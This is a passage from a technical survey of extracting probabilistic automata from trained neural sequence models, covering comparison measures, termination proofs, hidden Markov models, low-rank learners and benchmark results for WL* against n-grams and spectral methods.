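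These errors don't all measure the same thing, because the test counts a mismatch when the automaton's and the network's next-token distributions fall in different classes, and coarser classes are easier to match. With three bins, a class records only whether each symbol's probability reaches one third or two thirds. An automaton could therefore score well and still give the wrong probability for every symbol below one third.

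### Large vocabularies

The maximum difference has a similar weakness. For example, a model might generate each of the ten digits with probability 0.1 after one prefix, and each of the letters from a to j with probability 0.1 after another. The distributions are t-equal at t = 0.1 because each token's probability differs by at most 0.1, even though no token can follow both prefixes. Their total variation distance is half of 20 × 0.1, which is 1, the largest possible value.

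If WL* merges the two prefixes and they are equally likely, the resulting state gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 0.05. It generates a letter half the time where the model would always generate a digit. The equivalence query does not detect this error because it uses the same measure, and each probability is off by only 0.05.

A smaller tolerance does not remove the problem if the vocabulary is large. Two uniform distributions on disjoint sets of 1,000 tokens differ by only 0.001 in the probability of any token. Quantization has the same problem, since with fewer than ten bins all the probabilities in the example with digits and letters fall in the lowest bin.

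The weakness does not appear when the alphabet is small enough. The total variation distance between two distributions equals the sum of all the increases from one to the other, and also the sum of all the decreases. With three possible outcomes, either the increases or the decreases consist of at most one entry, so the distance equals the maximum difference. The parity automaton has three outcomes, its two symbols and the end of the string. With k outcomes, the total variation distance can be up to ⌊k/2⌋ times the maximum difference, though it can never exceed 1.

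### What other comparisons preserve

The right measure depends on what the automaton must reproduce accurately. The table compares four pairs of distributions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution in each pair to the second.

| Distributions | Maximum difference | Total variation | KL | Same top symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on ten digits; uniform on ten letters | 0.1 | 1 | infinite | no |
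| (0.451, 0.449, 0.1); (0.449, 0.451, 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00001 bits | no |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01); (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.4 bits | yes |
| (0.6, 0.399, 0.001); (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | yes |

Total variation distance limits the error in the probability of any set of next tokens. If the distance is at most 0.1, for example, the probability that the next token is a digit changes by at most 0.1. A maximum difference of 0.1 guarantees this bound only for single tokens.

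The noise-and-gap argument also works for total variation distance, since it uses only the triangle inequality, but the noise can be much larger. An error of 0.00001 on each of 50,000 tokens gives a distance of 0.25. A tolerance large enough to absorb this noise could also hide real differences between states.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(σ) log₂( p(σ) / q(σ) ).

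The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode symbols drawn from p with a code designed for q. A small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, and by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of 0.01 bits limits the distance to about 0.06. The converse fails because the divergence is infinite whenever q rules out a symbol that p allows, however rare that symbol is. That property is useful if the automaton must never treat a possible token as impossible. But the divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so the noise-and-gap argument does not apply to it.

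Comparing top symbols or rankings preserves decisions that depend only on order. Carrasco and colleagues prove that two distributions have the same top r symbols exactly when the word error rate for the top r is zero. They prove a similar result for rankings and a version of normalized discounted cumulative gain, a score that gives more weight to the highest places in a ranking. A user who plans to judge an automaton by one of these scores can therefore learn it with the matching equivalence. On SPiCe 1, the learner compared probabilities but the test compared top symbols, so an automaton could pass its equivalence query and still have a word error rate of 0.376.

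These equivalences become stricter as r grows. In experiments on file-system logs, Mayr and colleagues obtained 1,616 states by comparing the top three symbols and 8,837 by comparing the ranking of the top six. The larger automaton was so incomplete that 91% of the test logs led to an undefined state.

### The gap in learning from samples

Theorists who study learning from samples have a similar notion of a gap between states. Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, proved that a learner can, with high probability, find a good approximation to a PDFA from a polynomial number of samples. They argue that this number must depend on how distinguishable the states are and the expected string length, as well as the usual parameters. They measure error by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite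 State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* simplifies the algorithms and strengthens the results by using variation distance instead.

Balle, Castro and Gavaldà (2010), in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, call a PDFA μ-distinguishable if every two states differ by at least μ in the probability of generating some complete string. γ is instead based on next-token probabilities after a given suffix. For the parity automaton, γ is 0.2 but μ is only 0.05, the difference between the two states' probabilities of stopping immediately. The differences are smaller for longer strings.

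The two measures can be much further apart. Without flips, the last bit of the earlier source is the parity of a secret subset of the n random bits before it. For any two of its states, there is a suffix after which some token has probability 1 from one state and 0 from the other, so γ is 1. But if the subset includes the first bit, the probabilities that the two states after that bit assign to any complete string differ by only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about two in a million for n = 20.

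Balle and colleagues use these sources to prove a lower bound. They consider learners that identify states by comparing two sets of prefixes and estimating the largest difference in the probability of any string that follows. Clark and Thollard's algorithm and the other known algorithms of its kind can be written in this form. Such a learner needs more than (1/μ)ᶜ queries for every c below 1, unless its queries require extremely precise answers or involve extremely rare prefixes. This is because there are 2ⁿ possible secret subsets, and an adversary can answer each query so that it eliminates only a small fraction of them.

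Answering one such query can also take many samples. In the parity automaton, the prefixes a and b lead to different states. By Balle and colleagues' formula, about 730,000 sampled strings are enough to estimate μ for these states to within 0.025 with 95% confidence, if the query's cut-off for rare prefixes is 0.1. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough. With access to next-token distributions, a learner needs only one query per prefix to detect the difference of 0.2.

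The lower bound does not cover next-token queries, which make the parity source easy to learn. But the probability thresholds in WL* can make it harder again. Suppose the last bit is flipped with probability 0.1, and two states predict it differently only after four more random bits. The separating suffix consists of those four bits and the last one, so its score is 1/16 × 0.1, or about 0.006. A threshold of 0.01 excludes this suffix, and the learner may merge the two states even though their predictions for the last bit differ by 0.8.

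When a learner estimates probabilities from samples, it can let its tolerance shrink as evidence accumulates. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, do this while reading strings in batches. They compare how often each continuation follows two states, and reject a merge if some pair of frequencies differs by more than

√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of strings that have passed through the states and α controls how often the test wrongly rejects a merge. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.27 for 100 strings per state and 0.027 for 10,000. An observed difference of 0.2 is therefore too small to prevent a merge at 100 strings per state, but large enough from about 185. The learner can undo a merge that later data contradict.

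Baumgartner and Verwer bound the probability of wrongly rejecting a merge by 2α for each comparison, and show that enough samples make wrong merges as unlikely as the user wants. They define distinguishability by prefix probabilities, which gives 0.2 for the parity automaton instead of 0.05. Their guarantee for the whole automaton still requires the user to supply a lower bound on the distinguishability and upper bounds on the number of states and the expected string length. It does not ensure efficiency, because the time for a comparison can grow exponentially with the length of the continuations.

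A shrinking tolerance suits sampling error but not the noise in a trained network, because more queries do not reduce that noise. If WL* lowered its tolerance toward zero as it collected more answers, the tolerance would eventually fall below 2η, and WL* would start splitting states because of the network's errors.

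## When does the learner stop, and which models keep it running?

Carrasco and colleagues prove that a learner that sorts distributions into fixed classes always stops if the target's quotient automaton has finitely many states and the equivalence query is perfect, meaning it returns a counterexample whenever one exists. They also prove that the quotient is finite exactly when some PDFA matches the target, meaning the two models' distributions fall in the same class after every string. The learner therefore succeeds on every target that has a matching PDFA. A learner that compares distributions using a tolerance instead can run forever, even on a target that a one-state PDFA would match.

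### Why a finite quotient is enough

As in exact L*, the termination proof counts the distinct red rows in the observation table. If the quotient has n states, the table never has more than n distinct red rows. It starts with one, and every repair adds at least one more. Every counterexample also adds at least one, either because one of its prefixes has a new row or because the table becomes inconsistent and needs a repair.

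Every counterexample either adds a new row to the table or makes the table inconsistent. Suppose one did neither. The learner would then build the same hypothesis as before, which is wrong about the counterexample. But the counterexample is now a red prefix, and a hypothesis is always right, up to the equivalence, about every red prefix, so this is a contradiction.

The number of distinct rows can rise at most n − 1 times, so the learner makes at most n − 1 repairs and receives at most n − 1 counterexamples. Its final hypothesis is the quotient.

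The second theorem follows. If the quotient is finite, the learner stops, and choosing one distribution from each class turns its answer into a PDFA that matches the target. Conversely, if a PDFA with m states matches the target, any two prefixes that reach the same state are equivalent, so the quotient has at most m states.

Neither theorem helps a user decide whether to keep waiting for the learner to stop. Any finite set of query answers is consistent with some PDFA, such as a tree with one state per queried string, and also with models whose quotients are infinite. A learner that has found 5,000 states may therefore need only one more, or it may never stop.

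A network on a computer always has a finite quotient. A recurrent network whose memory consists of 100 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ internal states, so the theorem guarantees that even exact L* will stop eventually, but no computer could run for as long as that bound allows. Models with infinite quotients are still a useful guide, because a network that imitates one closely is likely to have a quotient far too large to learn.

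### Infinitely many distributions, ten states

Suppose a model over the single symbol a stops with probability 1/(n + 2) after n symbols. Its next-token distribution is different for every n, so the quotient under exact equality is infinite. Under quantization with κ = 10, the quotient has ten states.

| Symbols so far | Probability of stopping | Bins for (a, end) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | (5, 5) |
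| 1 | 1/3 | (6, 3) |
| 2 | 1/4 | (7, 2) |
| 3 | 1/5 | (8, 2) |
| 4 to 7 | 1/6 to 1/9 | (8, 1) |
| 8 | 1/10 | (9, 1) |
| 9 or more | 1/11 or less | (9, 0) |

Strings of nine or more symbols all share a state because their class never changes again. Strings of four to seven symbols also share a class, but each length needs its own state because each is a different distance from the next change. That makes nine states for lengths 0 to 8 and one for everything longer.

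The table learner first finds five states, because the row for five a's equals the row for four, which closes the table. This hypothesis loops on the fifth state and is wrong after eight a's. Given that counterexample, the learner adds the missing rows, then the columns a, aa and aaa, which separate the strings of four to seven a's one at a time. The next hypothesis is correct.

The same reasoning gives exactly κ states for any κ. The precision the user chooses therefore determines the size of the automaton, and the target has no "true" number of states for the learner to find.

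A tolerance of 0.1 gives similar results. If a deterministic grouping puts two lengths together, it must keep adding later lengths to that group, so the group's stopping probabilities approach zero. The group is then a clique only if it starts at length eight or later, so the smallest grouping has nine states. A PDFA whose states don't have to be cliques needs only four. It has one state for each of the lengths 0, 1 and 2, and one for all longer strings. This last state stops with probability 0.1, which is within 0.1 of 1/5 and of every smaller probability.

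### A one-state model that grouping cannot find

For a tolerance, the natural counterpart of a finite quotient is a finite grouping of all strings. Any two strings in a group must have t-equal distributions after every continuation, and appending the same symbol to every string in a group must produce strings that also share a group. Carrasco and colleagues show that such a grouping always yields a PDFA within t of the target. The converse holds for equivalences but not for tolerances, so a PDFA within t of the target can exist even when no such grouping does.

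Their counterexample is the one-symbol model from the discussion of transitivity. In that model, the symbol a has probability 0.4 after strings of special length (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on) and 0.6 after all others. No two strings of special length can share a group at t = 0.15, so every valid grouping has infinitely many groups, even though a one-state PDFA stays within 0.1 of the model.

No finite number of groups is enough here because the gaps between special lengths keep widening. All strings in a group must be the same number of symbols away from the next special length, and that number has no upper limit. If every third length were special instead, three groups would be enough, one for each remainder when the length is divided by three. The groups are needed only to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, and the one-state PDFA ignores that difference while staying within the tolerance.

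WL* would run forever on this target if its equivalence query were perfect. The learner's clusters are cliques, so a cluster cannot contain both kinds of distribution, and every state assigns a probability of exactly 0.4 or 0.6 to the symbol *a*. A finite automaton over one symbol eventually cycles, but the target's sequence of probabilities never does, so every hypothesis is wrong by 0.2 after some string. A sampled query would probably end the run anyway, because only about one string in 11,000 has 15 or more symbols.

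Quantization with bins narrow enough to guarantee the tolerance does no better, because those bins also separate 0.4 from 0.6. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that learning with tolerances is not yet well understood.

The termination proof applies when t-equality is transitive on the target's distributions. This is in effect the case when the target is a network that closely imitates a PDFA whose different distributions are far enough apart, and the tolerance is in the safe range.

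### Counting

Some models have few next-token distributions but still need infinitely many states. One example is a model that generates some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The first symbol is always a. After each a, the next symbol is a or b with equal probability. Once the b's begin, they continue until there are as many b's as a's, and then the string stops. After a prefix it could not have generated, the model stops with probability 1.

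This model has only four next-token distributions, but two runs of a's with different lengths are never equivalent. For example, three a's followed by three b's is certain to stop, while five a's followed by three b's is certain to continue with another b. These two distributions have different supports, different top symbols and different bins for every κ above 1, so none of the equivalences described earlier makes the quotient finite.

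A tolerance does not help either. A PDFA has finitely many states, so two runs of different lengths must lead to the same state. After the right number of b's, the PDFA gives the same distribution for both, while the target gives b probability 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the PDFA must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

A worst-case error can be rare. An automaton that counts up to ten a's needs 21 states: one for the start, ten for the a's and ten for the number of b's still to come. It goes wrong only on strings with more than ten a's, which make up one string in 1,024. The learner keeps running on such a target because the equivalence query requires agreement on every string, however unlikely.

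### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model also has finitely many states, but its output does not determine which state it is in. The best prediction depends on a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Write Tₓ(i, j) for the probability that the model in hidden state i emits x and moves to j. If the belief is η, the probability of x is

P(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ η(i) · Tₓ(i, j),

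and the belief after x is

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) · Tₓ(i, j) / P(x).

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the symbol, so the beliefs and their updates form a deterministic automaton. But there may be infinitely many beliefs.

Two hidden states are enough for this. Suppose a source starts in state X. From X it always emits a, and then stays in X or moves to Y with equal probability. From Y it either emits a and stays, or emits b and returns to X, again with equal probability. The source never stops. A b reveals that the hidden state is now X, and each a after that makes Y more likely:

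| a's since the last b | Belief in Y | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

Every row has a different next-token distribution, so an exact PDFA would need infinitely many states.

According to Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, hidden Markov models normally have infinitely many beliefs. They describe a model with two states and two symbols whose beliefs form a Cantor set, which is the set of points left after removing the middle of an interval, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The exceptions include models in which the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state, the same condition that makes a PDFA deterministic.

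### When old symbols stop mattering

A small automaton can still approximate the source with hidden states X and Y, because the probability of b approaches 1/2 as the run of a's gets longer. Quantization with κ = 10 gives six states, one for each run length from 0 to 4 and one for all longer runs.

More generally, suppose that for some length L, any two strings that end in the same L symbols have t-equal next-token distributions. An automaton can use the last L symbols as its state, or the whole string if it is shorter than L. Giving each state the distribution after its own string keeps every prediction within t. These states also satisfy the conditions for a finite grouping, since strings that share their last L symbols still share them after the same symbols are added to both. With k symbols the automaton has 1 + k + k² + … + kᴸ states, although many of them can often merge. In the example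 with X and Y, L = 4 works for t = 0.1 and gives 31 states, of which five are enough.

A hidden Markov model forgets in this way if every symbol can accompany a move from any hidden state to any other. Each update then shrinks the difference between two beliefs by at least a fixed factor, under a suitable measure of difference. But a finite automaton doesn't have to forget. The parity automaton has two states, which always record whether the number of a's so far is odd.

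A model is hard to approximate if it has infinitely many states and does not forget. For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin gives a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, and the other does the reverse. This is a hidden Markov model with two hidden states and no movement between them. After d more a's than b's, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1 in favour of the first coin, so the prediction depends on d, which has no limit.

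Any PDFA has finitely many states, so two of the strings made of 0, 100, 200 and so on a's must lead to the same state. If the same number of b's, midway between their lengths, is added to both, one string has far more a's than b's and the other has far fewer. The target's probability of a is then about 2/3 after the first and 1/3 after the second. The PDFA gives the same probability after both, so it must be wrong by almost 1/6 or more after at least one of them.

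Failures are rare here too. Once one symbol leads by ten, the lead has only about a one in 500 chance of disappearing, so a 21-state automaton that stops counting at a lead of ten would seldom be far off.

Forgetting guarantees finitely many groups with a tolerance but not with bins. For example, a one-symbol model might give the symbol *a* probability 0.5 − 0.1/(n + 1) when the length n is special and 0.5 + 0.1/(n + 1) otherwise, with the same widening gaps between special lengths as before. These probabilities converge to 0.5, so any positive tolerance merges all sufficiently long strings. But with an even number of bins, 0.5 is an edge, so special lengths always fall in a different bin from the others, and the learner never stops.

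### Causal states

Physicists studying the structure of random processes arrived at much the same construction in a field called computational mechanics. Its basic rule, stated in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), is that two histories are equivalent if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future. *Computational Mechanics* defines causal states as the classes of equivalent histories under this rule. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine, the smallest deterministic model that predicts the process exactly.

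Exact L* looks for the same kind of object, but causal states usually describe a process that has been running forever, so the pasts are infinite. The congruence that Carrasco and colleagues use compares finite strings from a known start, including strings of probability zero. An observer who joins a running process may need time to work out its current state. If the process alternates between a and b, the observer can't predict the first symbol but can predict all the others. The observer's state before seeing a symbol is transient because it never recurs, while the two alternating states are recurrent.

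*Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) explains that if a process has finitely many recurrent causal states, its ε-machine is a finite deterministic model. The deterministic model is unique, though sometimes infinite. Nondeterministic models of the same process can be much smaller, but no one has found a canonical smallest one.

Computational mechanics also offers a measure of size that can stay finite when the number of states does not. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states,

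C = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s),

where π(s) is the proportion of time the process spends in state s. For the source with hidden states X and Y, the proportion of time spent n a's after the last b is (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺². The entropy comes to about 2.7 bits, as much as for six or seven equally likely states. Runs of ten or more a's account for only 0.6% of the time, so a learner that ignored them would lose little.

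When a process has uncountably many causal states, its statistical complexity is infinite. Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast this complexity grows as the states are distinguished more finely. Most of the fine detail may be rare, though. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) reports that, for one such process, the probability of visiting ever finer subdivisions of the states falls exponentially.

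### Combining histories instead of merging them

L* needs a new state whenever a row differs from all earlier rows. A less demanding approach keeps a new row only when it is not a weighted sum of earlier ones. In the two-coin example, the distribution over futures after any string is a mixture of two fixed distributions, one per coin. Among strings of length two, the distribution after ab is halfway between those after aa and bb. The distributions after two strings of each length are enough to describe the distributions after all the others, although a PDFA would need infinitely many states.

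In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) study targets with this property. They fix the string length at T and form a matrix for each shorter length t. The matrix has a column for every history of length t and a row for every possible remainder, and each cell holds the probability of the remainder given the history. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns needed to express all the others as weighted sums, and the rank of the model is the largest rank of any of these matrices. A hidden Markov model with S hidden states has rank at most S.

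Their learner chooses histories and receives random continuations. With high probability, it returns a model whose distribution over whole strings is within any chosen total variation distance of the target's. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the alphabet size, T and the inverse of the error. This settles a question left open by Kakade and colleagues, whose own learner for random continuations needed a further condition on the target.

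For each length, the learner keeps a small set of histories and the coefficients that express their one-symbol extensions in terms of the set for the next length. To generate a string, it maintains a combination of these histories and updates it after every symbol. Small errors in the coefficients can grow exponentially over a long string. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimization problem at each step that moves the estimate to a valid distribution close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

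This learner always stops because the strings have a fixed length, so only the amount of work it needs is uncertain. Its output is harder to read than a PDFA because its "state" is a list of coefficients that can take infinitely many values. Its guarantee covers the distribution over whole strings, so its next-token predictions can be badly wrong after unlikely prefixes even when the guarantee holds.

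*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* takes a related approach, using logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. It builds matrices of these logits, with histories as rows and pairs of a continuation and a next token as columns, and measures how well a low-rank matrix can approximate them. The i-th singular value, which shows how much the i-th dimension contributes, is roughly proportional to i^(−α). If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas if α is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. α was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and about 0.37 for an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b, so the structure comes from training.

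A model with exact logit rank d corresponds to a simple recurrent system whose memory is a vector of d numbers. Each token multiplies the vector by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and another matrix turns the result into logits. Such systems can be far more compact than automata. For example, the source whose last bit is a noisy parity of earlier bits has logit rank 2, but a PDFA for it needs more states as the string length grows.

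Real models have only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* gives a polynomial-time learner for this case, provided that the approximation error falls at least as fast as a large constant power of 1/d as the rank d increases. For the one-billion-parameter OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only like 1/d⁰·¹, so halving it takes a rank about a thousand times higher, and the theorem does not cover this model. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a model of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and the learned model generated readable sentences.

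### Progress and early stopping

Weiss and colleagues prove that WL* keeps making progress, but not that it finishes. As long as it runs, it adds a new row after a finite number of operations. Repairing closedness adds a row, and so does every counterexample. Repairing consistency adds only a column, but a table with a given number of rows allows a limited number of such repairs. Clustering also ends, because after the first rough grouping it only splits clusters. The hypothesis is within tolerance on every row's prefix, so this guarantee covers more prefixes as rows are added.

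This makes it reasonable to stop early, and Weiss and colleagues built the algorithm to allow it. The user can limit the number of rows, the number of columns and the running time. When the learner reaches the column limit, it keeps adding rows but stops checking for consistency. When it reaches the row or time limit, it builds an automaton from the current table and accepts it. Most of their runs on competition data ended at such a limit.

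If the learner adds no new columns, it may put prefixes that differ only in later predictions in the same state. It can still separate them when it makes the clusters deterministic, but only if the table contains their extensions and those extensions are in different clusters.

If the learner runs out of rows before the table is finished, it has to guess many transitions. Each row except ε supplies one transition directly. If 5,000 rows become 5,000 states over an alphabet of 60 symbols, the automaton has 300,000 transitions, and the table supplies 4,999 of them. The learner fills in the rest by looking for similar rows, but an unfinished table may have none within tolerance, in which case the successor it picks can be wrong by any amount.

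### States behind a rare symbol

Limits on size cannot prevent the learner from using rows on parts of the target that rarely occur. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this by adding a third symbol, c, to the small PDFA from their worked example. Every state emits c with a tiny probability, and from each state c leads to a different state of an extremely large PDFA. A learner that treats all differences alike will try to reconstruct the large PDFA, even though it barely affects the strings the target generates. Handling likely prefixes first only postpones the work, because the learner has to empty its queue before it can build a hypothesis.

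Trained networks can easily have such regions. They seldom learn to give an impossible symbol a probability of exactly zero, and training never corrects their behaviour after such a symbol because no training string includes one. Weiss and colleagues call the resulting states "junk".

The two probability thresholds, one for new rows and one for separating suffixes, are meant to keep them out. If both are higher than the probability of c, the learner never explores what follows c unless a counterexample contains it, in which case all the counterexample's prefixes become rows. If c has a probability of one in a million at each step, a query that samples 1,000 strings of about ten symbols has about a 1% chance of including c.

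The automaton still needs a successor for c in every state, and the learner picks one by matching rows, so its predictions after c can be completely wrong. A perfect equivalence query would return such an error as a counterexample and force the learner to explore the large PDFA. The thresholds are therefore useful only with an equivalence query that tends to miss rare strings.

They also don't help with models that need many states for likely symbols. The prefix threshold applies only to the probability of the last symbol, not of the whole prefix. In the model that generates equal numbers of a's and b's, every further a has probability 0.5, so a run of a thousand a's passes a threshold of 0.01 even though the model almost never produces such a run.

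The suffix threshold can make the learner miss a difference between two prefixes even when a continuation is possible after one and impossible after the other. In the same model, ab always stops, and aab always continues with another b. The two suffixes that separate a from aa are b followed by stopping, which has probability 0.5 after a and 0 after aa, and bb, which has probability 0 after a and 0.5 after aa. A suffix's score is the smaller of its two probabilities, so both score zero, and any positive threshold rejects them. The learner can then separate a from aa only if the table also contains ab and aab, whose rows fall in different clusters.

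## How closely have extracted automata matched trained networks?

Most published extractions from trained networks stopped when they reached a limit on time or table size, so the guarantees for finished runs do not apply to them. Researchers have instead compared each automaton with its network on samples of strings. The match was close or perfect when a very small PDFA had generated the network's training data. On natural data such as text, the match was usually poor, and counting short sequences of symbols worked better.

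### Scoring an automaton against its network

Weiss and colleagues used two scores that compare the automaton with the network rather than with the training data. The word error rate (WER) is the share of positions at which the automaton's most likely next symbol differs from the network's, so a perfect score is 0.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes the automaton's k most likely symbols, a₁ to aₖ, and adds up the probabilities that the network gives them, with less weight on lower places. It then divides by the best possible total, which comes from the network's own top symbols, b₁ to bₖ. With T for the network's next-token probabilities,

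NDCGₖ = Σ T(aᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ T(bᵢ) / log₂(i + 1),

where both sums run from i = 1 to k. A perfect score is 1.

Suppose the network gives 0 a probability of 0.525, 1 a probability of 0.425 and stopping 0.05, and the automaton ranks 1 above 0. The WER counts this position as an error. NDCG₂ is still 0.953, because the two symbols have similar probabilities and swapping them lowers the score only slightly.

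The WER measures only whether the top-ranked tokens match, regardless of how narrow the lead was. NDCG penalizes swaps between nearly tied tokens only slightly, but it excludes tokens ranked below k. Both scores use only the order of the automaton's probabilities, not their values. A one-state automaton with the distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would therefore get perfect scores against the parity automaton, whose two states rank the tokens in the same order. Rare prefixes also have little effect on either score, because the test strings are sampled from the network.

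Weiss and colleagues avoided probability-based scores because one rival method, spectral extraction, can return automata whose outputs are not probabilities. Spectral extraction fills a large matrix with the network's outputs and factorizes it into a nondeterministic weighted automaton. The other rival methods were ALERGIA, which merges states based on sampled strings, and n-grams, which predict each symbol from the previous n − 1 symbols.

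### Networks trained on small automata

The first tests used target automata that were already known. Weiss and colleagues took the seven Tomita grammars, small accept-or-reject languages over 0 and 1 that are a standard test for learning algorithms, and turned each one's automaton into a PDFA. In every state, generation stops with probability 0.05. Accepting states generate 0 with probability 0.665 and 1 with probability 0.285, and rejecting states swap these two probabilities.

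In the 2019 tests, each network was trained on most of a set of 20,000 strings drawn from one PDFA. Each had two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. WL* recovered exactly the original states and transitions from each of the seven networks in about a minute. The automata had two to five states, and their probabilities were within the tolerance.

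The noise-and-gap argument explains why these cases were easy. Accepting and rejecting states differ by 0.38 in the probability of a 0, so a tolerance of 0.1 is safe for any network whose probabilities are within 0.05 of the true ones.

N-grams performed well on the SPiCe datasets discussed below, so Weiss and colleagues added three PDFAs that no n-gram can represent, because the current state depends on the whole string. The first moves through a cycle of nine states whatever symbol it generates. The more likely symbol is 1 in the second, fifth and ninth states and 0 in the others. The second PDFA cycles through five states, and a different one of its five symbols is most likely in each. The third has four states, which record whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even.

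| Source | States found by WL* | WER of WL* | Spectral | N-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine-state cycle | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.004 |
| five-state cycle | 5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| parities of 0s and 1s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.020 |

WL* again recovered the exact structure every time. ALERGIA predicted nearly as well, but its automata had 56, 25 and 47 states, so a low WER does not mean that a learner has found the right states. On the parity source, the n-gram had a WER of 0.189 but an NDCG of 0.991. The source's two distributions are the near-tie from the example above and its mirror image, so each wrong prediction lowered the NDCG at that position by only about 0.05.

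WL* also came closer to failing on that source than the perfect scores suggest. The source's states differ by exactly 0.1 in the probability of a 0, the tolerance Weiss and colleagues used. A learner that received exact answers from the original PDFA would have treated all the distributions as t-equal and stopped at one state. WL* found four states because the network's probabilities were slightly further apart.

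### The SPiCe networks

The harder tests used ten datasets from SPiCe, the Sequence Prediction Challenge. Sets 0 to 3 are synthetic, and the others include text, software and biological data. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on each dataset and used all four methods to extract models from the network. The table lists word error rates.

| Set | Symbols | States in WL* | WL* | Spectral | N-gram | ALERGIA |
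|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4,988 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 20 | 152 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 10 | 962 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 10 | 675 | 0.327 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 33 | 4,999 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.639 |
| 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 20 | 4,996 | 0.626 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.735 |
| 9 | 11 | 4,992 | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.501 |
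| 10 | 20 | 4,987 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.810 |
| 14 | 27 | 4,999 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.641 |

WL* matched the networks most closely on sets 1 to 3, and spectral extraction was closest on set 0. N-grams were closest on the other six, often by a wide margin. On set 4, which consists of text, WL* differed from the network at 30% of positions, compared with 10% for the n-gram. WL* did better than spectral extraction on eight of the ten sets.

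The comparison slightly favours the spectral and n-gram methods, because the table reports the best score for each over many settings. Weiss and colleagues tried n-grams up to n = 6 and weighted automata of dozens of sizes. They adjusted the settings of WL* only for sets 1 to 3, after a looser tolerance had produced a one-state automaton on set 1. That was the only run on SPiCe data to pass its equivalence query. The other runs had each used between one and six counterexamples when they stopped.

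On seven sets, WL* found at least 4,987 states with a table limited to 5,000 rows. Nearly every row had become a separate state, so the learner had merged very few rows when it reached the limit.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the success of n-grams to local structure, which is common in real sequences. In English text, for example, the letters "th" make an "e" likely wherever they occur. An n-gram combines the counts from all those occurrences, here taken from five million strings sampled from the network. Its transitions are also known in advance, because each step drops the oldest symbol in its window and adds the new one.

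WL* starts instead from the beginnings of strings. With 33 symbols there are 37,060 prefixes of up to three symbols, far more than the table can hold. Once a string continues beyond the recorded prefixes, the automaton relies largely on guessed transitions, which probably explains much of the gap.

An n-gram is a PDFA with one state for each possible window, so there is a PDFA with 186,601 states that disagrees with the set 4 network at only 10% of positions. The result on this set shows that WL* did not find a good PDFA with 5,000 rows. It is not evidence that PDFAs cannot imitate the network, and it leaves open whether a good one of that size exists.

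### LSTMs and transformers in 2023

In their 2023 tests, Mayr and colleagues used fixed classes of distributions instead of a tolerance. They trained an LSTM on 1,400 TATA boxes from human DNA, six-letter sequences rich in A and T that help switch genes on and off. They then learned an automaton from the LSTM under each of four equivalences.

| Distributions count as the same when they have | States | Equivalence queries | Seconds |
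|---|---|---|---|
| the same bins, with κ = 10 | 811 | 102 | 328 |
| the same ranking of all symbols | 299 | 86 | 130 |
| the same top symbol | 79 | 55 | 66 |
| the same answer to whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G | 54 | 54 | 71 |

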